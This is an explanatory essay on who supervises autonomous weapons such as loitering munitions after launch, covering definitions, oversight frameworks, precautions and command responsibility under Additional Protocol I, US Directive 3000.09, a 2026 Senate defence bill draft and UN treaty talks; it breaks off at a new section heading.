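# Who supervises an autonomous weapon once it is in use: commanders, operators and military institutions

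## Ongoing control and how it can lapse

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. A person first decides what kind of target it will attack, such as radar transmitters or armoured vehicles. The weapon's sensors and software then determine which particular object it strikes, and when. Some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it, are autonomous weapons. A remotely piloted drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper is not, because people steer it throughout.

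The person who deploys an autonomous weapon does not choose each target, so armed forces have to decide who monitors it during use and what power that person has to intervene. Ongoing control is the control people exercise between activation and the end of the mission.

A commander might send twelve loitering munitions to search a 10 by 10 km square for armoured vehicles over six hours, approving the mission based on reconnaissance at the start. A lorry driving at 40 km/h crosses the square in 15 minutes, so the traffic there could change completely two dozen times during the mission. An attack in the last few minutes would be based on a judgement almost six hours old, unless somebody had renewed it.

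### What counts as autonomous

States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, according to a primer by the US Congressional Research Service (2026). Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) compared twelve official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* and found that they stress different aspects of the weapons, which leads to different approaches to the ethical and legal problems. The most important question for supervision is whether a definition leaves room for a person to intervene after launch.

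The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets out US policy on autonomous weapons. Its definitions, quoted in the Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, make a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An autonomous weapon counts as "human-supervised" if it is designed to let operators override it.

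Two Dutch government advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Public International Law (CAVV), use a narrower definition. Their *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), like their 2015 report, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching predefined criteria, after a person has decided to deploy it, in an attack that, "once launched, cannot be stopped by human intervention". If the twelve munitions had a working radio link and an abort command, they would be autonomous under the American definition but not under the Dutch one.

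The word "semi-autonomous" is used in different ways. In American usage it means a weapon that engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. AIV and CAVV use it for weapons with a high degree of autonomy over which people keep some control, including the Israeli Harpy, a munition that detects targets by itself. In its reply to the two bodies, the Dutch government observed that there is no international agreement on the boundary between full and partial autonomy.

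The American line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is not sharp either. It is debatable whether a commander's order to attack "the armoured vehicles in this square" selects a specific group or merely describes a type. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026) questions whether the categories are fine enough for different kinds of target group. It also points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them in the semi-autonomous class. An order would therefore be enough to move those weapons into the autonomous class.

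### Command, control and the loop

Armed forces work through a chain of command that runs from the political leadership down through successive commanders to the soldier at the console. Command is the authority to decide and give orders, along with responsibility for the results. Control means checking that events follow those orders and correcting them when they do not. The employing commander, the officer who authorises a weapon's use on a mission and sets its limits, can hand control to an operator and still hold command. That officer can also hold command over a weapon that nobody controls. American policy places a duty of care on both the commanders and the operators who authorise, direct or carry out the use of these weapons, as Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*.

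Engineers use "control" in a different sense, which doesn't require a person. A control system compares its output with its goal and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. A heat-seeking missile is under control in this sense until impact, even if no one on the ground can influence it any more.

Writers often describe the operator's position in relation to a loop, the repeated cycle in which a system observes, interprets, decides and acts. A person *in* the loop must approve each attack. A person *on* the loop watches, and the weapon attacks unless that person stops it. When people are *out of* the loop, the weapon attacks and no one can intervene.

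AIV and CAVV have dropped these terms because they did little to clarify the international talks. They prefer a five-level scale that Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini developed from work by Noel Sharkey. At level I a human selects the target and starts the attack. At level II the weapon suggests targets and a human chooses among them. From level III on, the weapon selects the target. At level III a human must approve its choice, and at level IV a human can only override the choice and abort the attack. At level V people set the weapon's goals at planning or activation and have no further part. Levels III, IV and V correspond roughly to in, on and out of the loop.

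The scale is tidier than the old vocabulary but has the same weakness. Level IV covers both a supervisor who has a clear view of the situation and several minutes to think, and one who has a frozen screen and two seconds.

### Two meanings of "deployed"

A weapon is called "deployed" both when its type enters service with the forces (fielding) and when someone switches on or launches a particular weapon for a mission (activation). A type may stay in service for twenty years, while an activation of the twelve munitions lasts six hours.

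Each activation needs supervision by the employing commander and the operators. Over its years of service, a weapon type also needs supervision by a fleet authority, the organisation that keeps the type fit for use and can withdraw it. If a software update makes the munitions mistake tractors for tanks, for example, an operator who happens to see one such error can abort that attack, but only an organisation with reports from many missions can notice the pattern and ground the type.

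Rules and institutions can also change while a type of weapon is in service. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. At the start of December, Vincent (2026) reported on preparations for a new command that the defense secretary had proposed two months earlier, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

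### Control before, during and after

Research on European Union agencies offers a useful way to divide control by time. Busuioc's *Accountability, Control and Independence* examines how much freedom these agencies really have from the bodies that set them up. It treats each agency as an agent and those who delegate powers to it as its principals, and it distinguishes three kinds of control.

Prior (*ex ante*) control sets the agent's mandate, which covers its tasks, powers and boundaries. In ongoing control, which begins after delegation, the principal steers the agent's actions directly and so takes back some of the discretion the mandate gave. Later (*ex post*) control is accountability, in which the agent explains and justifies its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Busuioc strictly separates accountability from ongoing control,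 since it makes sense to hold an agent to account only for decisions it was actually free to make.

Prior control of the twelve munitions consists of limiting them to the square, the six hours and the target type. Ongoing control is an operator's power to redirect or abort them. Later control consists of the report and any inquiry.

Busuioc also interviewed agency directors and management board members, some of whom described a large gap between written and real powers. The European Commission usually had one vote on a board, but it could stop a proposal by giving a warning in a preparatory meeting or hinting about funding. Written rules are therefore a poor guide to who controls what. With weapons, people are more likely to have less control than the rules give them, because a power to abort that is described in the manual may not work in the field.

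In one of Busuioc's scenarios, an agency acts freely within its mandate, nobody interferes, and afterwards it answers for what it did. A weapon could not do without a supervisor in the same way, even with tight limits and a thorough inquiry afterwards. An agency's staff know that they will have to answer, and they can adjust their conduct as they go. A munition cannot answer to anyone, so the prospect of an inquiry influences only the people around it. If they have no means of interfering after launch, that prospect can improve only the orders they gave beforehand.

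### The nine blocks

In doctoral research at Delft supported by the Royal Netherlands Army, Ilse Verdiesen and her supervisors, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum, adopted this division by time and added a division by level. *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Verdiesen, 2024) presents a framework with three layers, adapted from a model of cyberspace. The technical layer is the weapon itself, with its inputs, internal feedback and output. In the socio-technical layer, operators and commanders interact with the weapon through procedures and interfaces. In the governance layer, institutions such as ministries, inspectorates, courts and parliaments supervise those people. The three layers and three phases give nine blocks, which Verdiesen filled with the instruments that the Dutch armed forces use for weapons in general.

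| Layer | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Mission mandate | 2. Targeting process | 3. Post-mission review |
| Socio-technical | 4. Rules of engagement, command relationships, area of responsibility | 5. Forward air control | 6. After-action report |
| Technical | 7. Weapon control status | 8. Missile guidance, or nothing for fire-and-forget weapons | 9. Battle damage assessment |

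Before a mission, the United Nations or NATO issues a mandate that describes the force's tasks but contains nothing specific about the use of weapons. The rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may use force, follow from the mandate. They in turn determine the options for the weapon control status, a setting that fixes the level of control over a weapon.

During the mission, the targeting process links strategy to individual strikes. This planning cycle has six steps: the commander's intent and guidance, target development, analysis of available capabilities, the commander's decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment of the results. At the level below, a forward air controller can direct the release of a weapon. At the technical level, some guided missiles correct their own course, but most weapons have no feedback loop after launch.

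After a strike, analysts establish whether it destroyed its target and what else it damaged. Their battle damage assessment goes into the after-action report, and these reports should go into the review that the government sends to parliament. That review gives the rules of engagement and the number of times the force used its weapons. The government sometimes orders a second evaluation five years later, but this is not a regular procedure.

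Findings from Dutch reviews often fail to reach the next mandate. Verdiesen suggests this is because the UN or NATO writes the mandate, while the review is national. Lessons are applied more readily at lower levels, where the armed forces control the whole process and officers can change the rules of engagement after reading the reports.

The grid's columns follow different timescales, a problem Verdiesen does not discuss. The mandate comes before the troops leave home, the after-action report follows each use of a weapon, and the review takes place once the whole operation is over. If the twelve munitions fly on one morning of a six-month operation, that morning is already "after" for the prosecutor who reads the report a week later, but still "during" for the members of parliament waiting for the review. Anyone checking whether a block is empty must therefore first decide which timescale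 applies. For ongoing control, it is the six hours between activation and the end of the munitions' mission.

### The missing control over single actions

Verdiesen applied the grid to autonomous weapons and identified two gaps, both in the middle column. The first is a control gap in the socio-technical layer, where people have no instrument for controlling the particular actions a fully autonomous weapon takes while it runs. The second is a monitoring gap in the governance layer, where no independent institution monitors the operation while it is under way.

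The control gap rests on the idea of executive autonomy, which goes back to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture* (1995), he argued that autonomy is a relation. In the later formula that Verdiesen uses, a subject is autonomous about a particular goal with respect to another party. An agent has executive autonomy if it is free to choose its means while someone else sets its goal. It has goal autonomy if it can set its own goals, and social autonomy if it can carry them out without other agents. Verdiesen argues that even a fully autonomous weapon has executive autonomy at most, because people set its goals and decide to use it. She concludes that if the weapon chooses its means independently of the operator, the operator has no control over those choices.

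The freedom to choose means can include much of what people want to supervise, though the word "executive" makes it sound modest. In Verdiesen's example, a drone picks its own route to a destination the operator has entered. But if the goal is to destroy armoured vehicles within a square, the means include attacking one vehicle rather than another, along with anyone standing beside it.

The conclusion is also stronger than the premise allows. Autonomy is a relation, so it can hold for one matter and not for another. A munition may select which vehicle to attack autonomously but depend entirely on the operator for whether it keeps searching. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent*, developed a theory of *adjustable* autonomy, in which the party that delegates a task can widen or narrow the freedom of the party that carries it out. Executive autonomy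 rules out dictating every step, but it still allows the delegating party to cancel the task.

The gap results from the definition. Verdiesen adopts the one from AIV and CAVV, mainly because it mentions predefined criteria and a human decision to deploy, which suits the way armed forces plan attacks. That definition also says that no one can stop the attack after launch, so the absence of ongoing control follows by definition, and no study of armed forces could show otherwise. AIV and CAVV hold that such weapons are incompatible with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and want an explicit ban. In their view, the block should stay empty because the weapons should not be used.

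The clause is also somewhat unclear about which weapons it covers. "An attack, once launched" may refer to the launch of the twelve munitions or to the final dive of one of them. If it means the launch, the clause covers only munitions that accept no commands for the entire six hours. If it means the dive, the clause covers almost every munition, since there is nearly always a last moment after which an abort comes too late. An artillery shell reaches that moment when it leaves the barrel, but this troubles few people because the crew aimed it at a particular place seconds earlier. An autonomous weapon is harder to supervise because it selects its target long after the human decision. If it accepts commands until the dive, a supervisor has most of those hours in which to act.

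Verdiesen borrows from Busuioc but mistakenly describes ongoing control as a state in which people specify the goals before deployment and leave the specific actions open. Busuioc uses those words to describe discretion, which ongoing control reduces. On Verdiesen's wording, a carefully drafted order at launch would already count as ongoing control. Busuioc's sense suits weapons better because somebody has to be able to interfere after the launch.

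For weapons that still accept commands, the block contains an operator, a screen and an abort command. It is uncertain whether this supervision works, and Verdiesen herself calls it an open question how far operators can supervise and intervene, given the speed and complexity of these systems. Supervision can lapse without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a ridge may cut off the radio signal, or two munitions may find targets at the same moment while a single operator is following all twelve video feeds. A dive may take ten seconds when the operator needs fifteen to recognise a school bus and react. At the end of a shift, the next operator may take over without hearing that a column of refugees has entered the square. In all of these cases, munitions classified as level IV are in practice operating at level V.

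Measures from the other columns affect ongoing control. Verdiesen argues that an operator who has trained on the weapon and expects questions afterwards is better able and more motivated to supervise it properly. This suggests that an abort button alone would fill the block rather poorly.

### The missing outside watcher

During an operation, commanders and their staffs keep reviewing targets, forces and results through the targeting process. Verdiesen identified this process as a supervision mechanism when she examined military practice, after her survey of the academic literature had found no mechanism for the governance layer during use. But the organisation that is fighting also runs the process, and no independent institution monitors it. Military courts can judge violations afterwards.

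Internal supervision may also be thinner for autonomous weapons than for other weapons, though Verdiesen does not put it this way. The targeting process assumes that people develop the targets and then assign forces to them. With the twelve munitions, people develop only a target type and an area. The munition selects the particular vehicle during the execution step, and the staff see that choice only at the assessment, after the strike.

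Verdiesen traces the consequences of having no independent outside oversight from block to block. Weaknesses in the operator's control can go unnoticed. Later, when commanders and operators have to account for an attack, the forum that hears them cannot independently confirm what happened. The same uncertainty carries over to the review for parliament. The problem is serious when the weapon selected the target itself, because no witness can explain the choice from memory.

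Still, the argument supports trustworthy records more directly than it supports live monitoring. A log that the unit could not alter, and that an inspector read the next morning, would address most of the concern. Live monitoring adds something only if the monitor can get somebody to act within the six hours, and then the armed forces face the awkward question of how a body outside the chain of command may interrupt a commander during a battle. Verdiesen's proposed remedy is the Glass Box method, which checks a system by its observable inputs and outputs.

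The evidence for the gap is provisional. Verdiesen revised the framework after experts from universities, the armed forces and industry commented on it at presentations and in interviews, but she writes that a structured validation has yet to be done. The framework's blocks also contain only Dutch instruments. A force that placed an inspector from outside the chain of command in its operations room could fill the empty block, but the Dutch instruments include no such inspector.

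## What law and policy require while the weapon is active

The law binds the commander and operators in the operations room, although no treaty requires an inspector there. Most of their duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts some of the protocol's rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

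The Protocol does not mention autonomous weapons. Its rules on attacks apply to people, whatever weapon they use, and the Pentagon's law of war manual takes the same view. If a munition hits a school bus, the legal question is therefore whether a person broke the law.

### Precautions in attack

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. They must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Several states declared when ratifying the Protocol that "feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances.

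The employing commander does most of this work before the twelve munitions take off. Paragraph 2(b) adds a duty that continues after the decision to attack. Someone must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The paragraph does not specify who must cancel or suspend an attack. The 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) applies the duty primarily to those who carry out the attack, but also to those who plan and decide on it. On ratifying the Protocol in 1998, the United Kingdom declared that the duty extends only to people who have the authority and practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. Under either interpretation, an operator with an abort button and permission to use it has the duty.

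Orders can break that link. Suppose the unit reserves the abort decision to the employing commander, who has no video feed. On the British interpretation, the operator has no duty under paragraph 2(b) because the operator lacks the authority to abort. The commander has that authority, but a reason to abort will become apparent to the commander only if the operator reports it.

How the law applies also depends on what counts as "the attack". If the whole six-hour mission is one attack, the commander decided on it at launch, and the duty to stop it lasts until the final munition has dived or landed. If each dive is a separate attack, it is hard to name anyone who decided on that attack and verified its target.

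The proportionality assessment can also change during an attack. Suppose the munitions have destroyed nine armoured vehicles, and a tenth strike would destroy one more and kill six bystanders. Six deaths may look proportionate to destroying ten vehicles but excessive for destroying one. The British and several other governments have declared that they assess the military advantage of an attack as a whole, not of its isolated parts. That makes sense when planning an attack, but an operator deciding whether to abort should weigh the deaths against the tenth vehicle alone, because the other nine are already destroyed.

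### Whether someone has to be watching

People can stop an attack only if they notice a reason to. Paragraph 2(b) may require them only to act on information that reaches them, or it may also require them to look for it.

The narrow reading has the wording on its side. For the planning stage the drafters demanded "everything feasible to verify", while for the later stage they wrote only "becomes apparent". They evidently knew how to demand an active search. Military practice points the same way. Gunners do not watch each shell in flight, and early versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile could fly for an hour or more without anyone being able to redirect them. States did not treat those weapons as unlawful for that reason. (Mines, which may wait for years with nobody present, have treaties of their own.)

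On the broad reading, someone must watch whenever feasible, because the duty of constant care covers the whole operation, including after launch. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law also words the rule on suspension more actively than the Protocol does, requiring each party to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack when the reasons for doing so become apparent. In addition, if the duty depended only on what people happened to see, a force could avoid it by switching off the screens.

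The comparison with artillery is also weak. A shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place the crew has chosen, whereas the munitions may strike anywhere in the square at any time over six hours, while traffic comes and goes.

The broad reading seems better for long missions with a working video link, although it rests more on the duty of constant care than on paragraph 2(b). The duty to watch is not absolute, since heavy jamming might make watching impossible, and a force short of operators could argue that it was not practicable. But Article 57 also covers the choice of weapon, so a commander who has one munition with a link and another without must ask whether using the first would reduce the danger to civilians.

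It is not settled whether Article 57 already requires effective human supervision and timely intervention. In 2021 the ICRC recommended new binding rules on autonomous weapons that would include both requirements, which suggests that not everyone thinks existing law is enough.

Even an attentive operator may see the reason to stop too late. At least ten people died when a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia on 12 April 1999. A crew member guided the first bomb by video from many kilometres away. According to NATO's commander, Wesley Clark, a passenger train came into the picture less than a second before impact. The crew then aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and it hit the train too.

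A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed the case in 2000 and found no sufficient basis for investigating the first bomb. The crew already knew about the train when they used the second, and the committee's members disagreed about whether that was reckless, although they all recommended against an investigation. An operator who sees one of the twelve munitions hit a tractor is in a similar position to the crew's with regard to the other eleven.

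### The commander's duty to prevent breaches

Article 87 requires states to make their military commanders prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol by members of the armed forces under their command and other people under their control. Where necessary, commanders must also suppress and report breaches. They must ensure, as far as their level of responsibility requires, that their subordinates know the law. A commander who learns that subordinates are about to commit a breach must take steps to stop them.

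Article 87 covers members of the armed forces and other persons, so it affects a munition only through the people who use it. An employing commander who hears during the six hours that an operator is knowingly letting the munitions attack farm vehicles must act at once, perhaps by replacing the operator or recalling the munitions. A brigade commander who learns that the employing commander has approved an unlawful mission must likewise intervene.

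The duty is to prevent breaches by people, so it does not by itself cover a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen. But once somebody notices the malfunction, letting the attack continue is a human decision.

### Command responsibility

Commanders who neglect these duties may be prosecuted under command responsibility, which makes a commander criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Article 86 of the Protocol contains an early version of this rule, and Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains a more detailed one. Both apply only if somebody else has committed an offence. The prosecution must also prove the commander's relationship to the offenders, what the commander knew, and what the commander failed to do.

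The superior must have effective control over the subordinates. In the Čelebići case, about crimes in a Bosnian prison camp, the Yugoslavia tribunal defined this as the material ability to prevent or punish their crimes. Rank alone does not prove effective control. If another unit lends operators for the mission, the commander employing them may have effective control over them even though their formal superior is elsewhere.

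International criminal courts have set different standards for what a commander must have known about subordinates' crimes. Under the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, a commander must have known about the crimes or had information that gave notice of them. Failing to seek information was not enough for liability. The Rome Statute also covers military commanders who "should have known", which an ICC chamber interpreted in 2009 as an active duty to find out what their troops are doing. The broad reading of Article 57 is similar, since it too gives no defence of ignorance to someone who should have checked.

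The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation. The ICC's appeal judges relied on this element when they acquitted the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba in 2018, by three votes to two. His troops had committed crimes in the Central African Republic while he was mostly in another country. The majority held that the trial judges had not sufficiently considered how hard it is for a remote commander to investigate and punish crimes. The Rome Statute further requires the crimes to result from the commander's failure to exercise proper control, and judges have disagreed about how close that link must be.

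Suppose an operator recognises a column of refugees, sees a munition turn towards it, and deliberately lets it dive. A second operator reports this to the employing commander, who does nothing while the first operator lets two more munitions do the same. This could meet all the elements of command responsibility: an offence by a human subordinate, the commander's knowledge of it, and a failure to use the power to stop it. The weapon's autonomy hardly affects this case, but it becomes a problem when no operator has committed a crime and the munition misclassified the refugees' tractors as armoured vehicles.

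### Whether a machine can be a subordinate

Some lawyers would also apply command responsibility to that mistake, by treating the weapon as the subordinate. In a 2020 article, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that the doctrine can cover commanders who deploy autonomous cyber weapons. They write about software that attacks computer systems, but the argument would extend to physical weapons.

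One argument for extending command responsibility to autonomous munitions is that the doctrine exists because commanders control forces that can do great harm, and a commander may have more control over a munition with an abort command than over a frightened young soldier with a rifle. For military commanders, Article 28 of the Rome Statute refers to "forces" under their effective command and control, and "forces" does not obviously exclude equipment. The extension would also cover a commander who should have known that the munitions were going wrong, even without proof that the commander did know.

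In a 2022 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Marta Bo, Laura Bruun and Vincent Boulanin treat command responsibility as applying only between people. On their view, a commander may be held responsible when human subordinates commit crimes with an autonomous weapon, but the weapon itself does not count as a subordinate.

The treaty texts favour SIPRI's position. Article 87 refers to persons, and the ICC has jurisdiction only over natural persons. The larger difficulty is that command responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate. War crimes require a guilty mind, usually intent or knowledge, and a munition that misclassifies a tractor has neither. If the weapon is the subordinate and has committed no crime, the commander has not failed to prevent one. Courts could drop the requirement of a guilty mind for machines, but that would create a new offence,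 and the Rome Statute requires judges to construe crimes strictly and not extend them by analogy.

Another, smaller obstacle is that nobody can punish a munition. Supporters of the extension can reply that a commander might repress the conduct by grounding the weapon or having it reprogrammed, which would at least keep it from happening again.

Extending command responsibility to autonomous weapons would also work least well in the cases where people most want it, those in which the commander cannot control the weapon. Effective control means a material ability to prevent a crime, and a commander who has launched munitions that accept no commands lacks that ability during the mission. The less control a commander has over a weapon, the less it resembles a subordinate. The prosecution would have to rely on the commander's conduct at launch, when the commander was not supervising anyone else's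 act.

### Liability for the decision to use the weapon

This is why liability for one's own decision may fit better. A commander who launches the munitions is using a weapon, as a gunner does, so a court can examine what the commander did and knew at the time without having to find that the machine committed an offence. The evidence would include the test results, the reconnaissance, and the limits set in the order.

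Proving the commander's state of mind can still be difficult. Sending the munitions to kill civilians is plainly criminal, but the case is harder when a commander hopes they will hit only armour and knows they sometimes make mistakes. The ICC's general rule requires intent and knowledge. Its judges have read this to mean that an accused who did not want a consequence must have been virtually certain it would follow. The Yugoslavia tribunal was less strict in the Galić case, about the siege of Sarajevo, where it held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes recklessness but not mere negligence.

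The difference could decide a case. Suppose trials show that one dive in twenty hits a civilian vehicle by mistake, that all twelve munitions dive, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one such error in a mission is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46,

or 46%. That is far from virtual certainty, but launching over a busy road with this knowledge could well be reckless. For a commander who orders ten such missions, 120 dives in all, the figure is 1 − 0.95¹²⁰, or about 99.8%. So the same commander might be almost certain of an error over the whole campaign without being certain about any single mission. Even then, an ICC prosecutor charging an attack on civilians would have to show that the commander had directed an attack at them, and an accepted error rate is an awkward basis for that charge.

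If commanders hear about the refugees in the third hour of the mission and let the munitions carry on, the prosecution could argue that they knowingly continued their own attack. This argument is stronger if the six hours count as a single attack. It is weaker if the charge rests only on a failure to act, because the Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions.

Direct liability therefore leaves gaps, especially for carelessness. The SIPRI study identifies difficulties in proving intent or knowledge and in tracing a violation to a particular person's conduct. A state's responsibility is broader, because Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may require it to pay compensation. This can help victims even where no individual is guilty of a crime, but the article does not specify when an operator should press the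 button.

### What the American directive requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. These duties continue after launch, because people direct and operate the weapons during the mission.

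The directive also requires the weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching the system's functions on and off. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI rules, also lists a requirement that people be able to intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways.

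The most important rule for an active weapon is that it must complete engagements within a time frame, geographic area and other relevant constraints consistent with the commander's and operators' intentions. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or obtain further operator input before continuing. If one of the twelve munitions drifted towards the edge of the square, it would have to break off or request operator input, and if the radio link were down, it could only break off.

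This rule covers limits that engineers can put into software. A munition can compare its position with a map and its flight time with a clock, but it can follow the commander's intentions only as far as somebody has entered them. If refugees enter the square in the third hour, the commander would no longer want attacks there, but the munition would still be inside its area and period, so these limits would not stop it. Somebody has to notice the change and send the munition new instructions.

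The directive does not require an operator to watch the weapon at all times. Autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts some human-supervised weapons, such as certain defences against incoming missiles. Much of the control the directive imposes comes from these reviews and from testing, which take place before any mission begins.

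The 2023 revision did little to change this. According to Breaking Defense, it lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but imposed no major new limitations. Klare (2023) judged in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that the revision seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. Congress has taken an interest in that power, and LawAI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act.

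The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline of 3 September for a further revision. No new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is still the best guide.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to object to a rapid update. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the update sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Limiting their judgement would directly affect an active mission.

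### The Senate committee's draft

A directive is an internal Pentagon instruction, which the Pentagon can change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting some of the rules into law. Its draft of the defence act for the 2027 fiscal year would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons and military AI so that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

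Under the draft, an autonomous weapon would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a method of intervention or termination
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control
- give its controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets

The committee would also set up an incident repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would essentially ban using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgement. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these weapons.

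The requirement for monitoring data may be the most useful part for supervision during a mission, because an operator who cannot see what the munition is about to hit can make little use of an abort command. The target-selection records would help an investigator establish afterwards why a munition selected a particular vehicle, and the repository could connect errors from different missions. But a weapon that allows supervision may still fly with nobody monitoring it. The duty to assign someone to monitor the weapon would have to come from the broader requirement that people employ these weapons in a way that enables human responsibility.

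Much would also depend on testing. The draft would put the Pentagon's operational test office in charge of checking that the weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in the same year's budget request.

The draft drew largely on a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It also took substantial portions from the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June. The draft followed a dispute over the Pentagon's own restraints. In January Hegseth had ordered a new policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Pentagon then took what the Arms Control Association called unprecedented coercive actions against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in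 fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

The committee approved its bill by 18 votes to 9, and the House version separately requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. A motion to move towards debate in the full Senate failed on 14 July by 50 votes to 46, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The motion needed 60 votes in favour. The House passed its version on 22 July.

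On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both versions. The bill text of the same date, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has section headings in its procurement and research titles on operational autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels, but none on general rules for supervising autonomous weapons or on an incident repository. Later titles could still contain these provisions, so it is unclear from the headings whether the negotiators kept the committee's framework. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers had not resolved all their differences. The June framework is therefore a committee proposal that commanders have no duty to follow.

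### The United Nations talks

States have been discussing rules on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group open to all parties to the treaty has been drafting a text whose central phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

The phrase combines "judgment", which American officials have long preferred and which a commander can exercise before launch, with "control", which many other governments insist on. "Context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary with the situation. A ship's crew defending itself against missiles on the open sea might need less control over each shot than a unit with munitions circling above a town.

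But the phrase alone does not specify when control must take place. A government could argue that limiting the weapon to a small area and a short period at launch is all the control the context requires. The group's 2023 report, which states adopted by consensus, lends some support to this view. Its examples of how to ensure compliance with the law are limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of the operation, along with training and instructions for operators. A force can put all of these in place before activation. A separate clause would be needed to require that somebody be able to stop the twelve munitions in the fifth hour.

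States could have agreed to start treaty negotiations based on the draft at the Convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. By midweek, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But decisions under the Convention require consensus, and the conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

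Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes this outcome to Russian and American opposition.

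The expert group will keep drafting until 2028 and is due to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A later meeting could still adopt the instrument as a binding protocol, but that would also require consensus, so a single state could block it.

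## Dividing the duty among commander, operator and institution

Article 57 does not specify who must stop an attack, and the central phrase of the UN draft calls for judgement and control without saying who must exercise them. Armed forces therefore have to assign the duty themselves. Proposals for doing so differ mainly in how much of the duty they give to operators once the weapon is in the air.

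### The people on the mission

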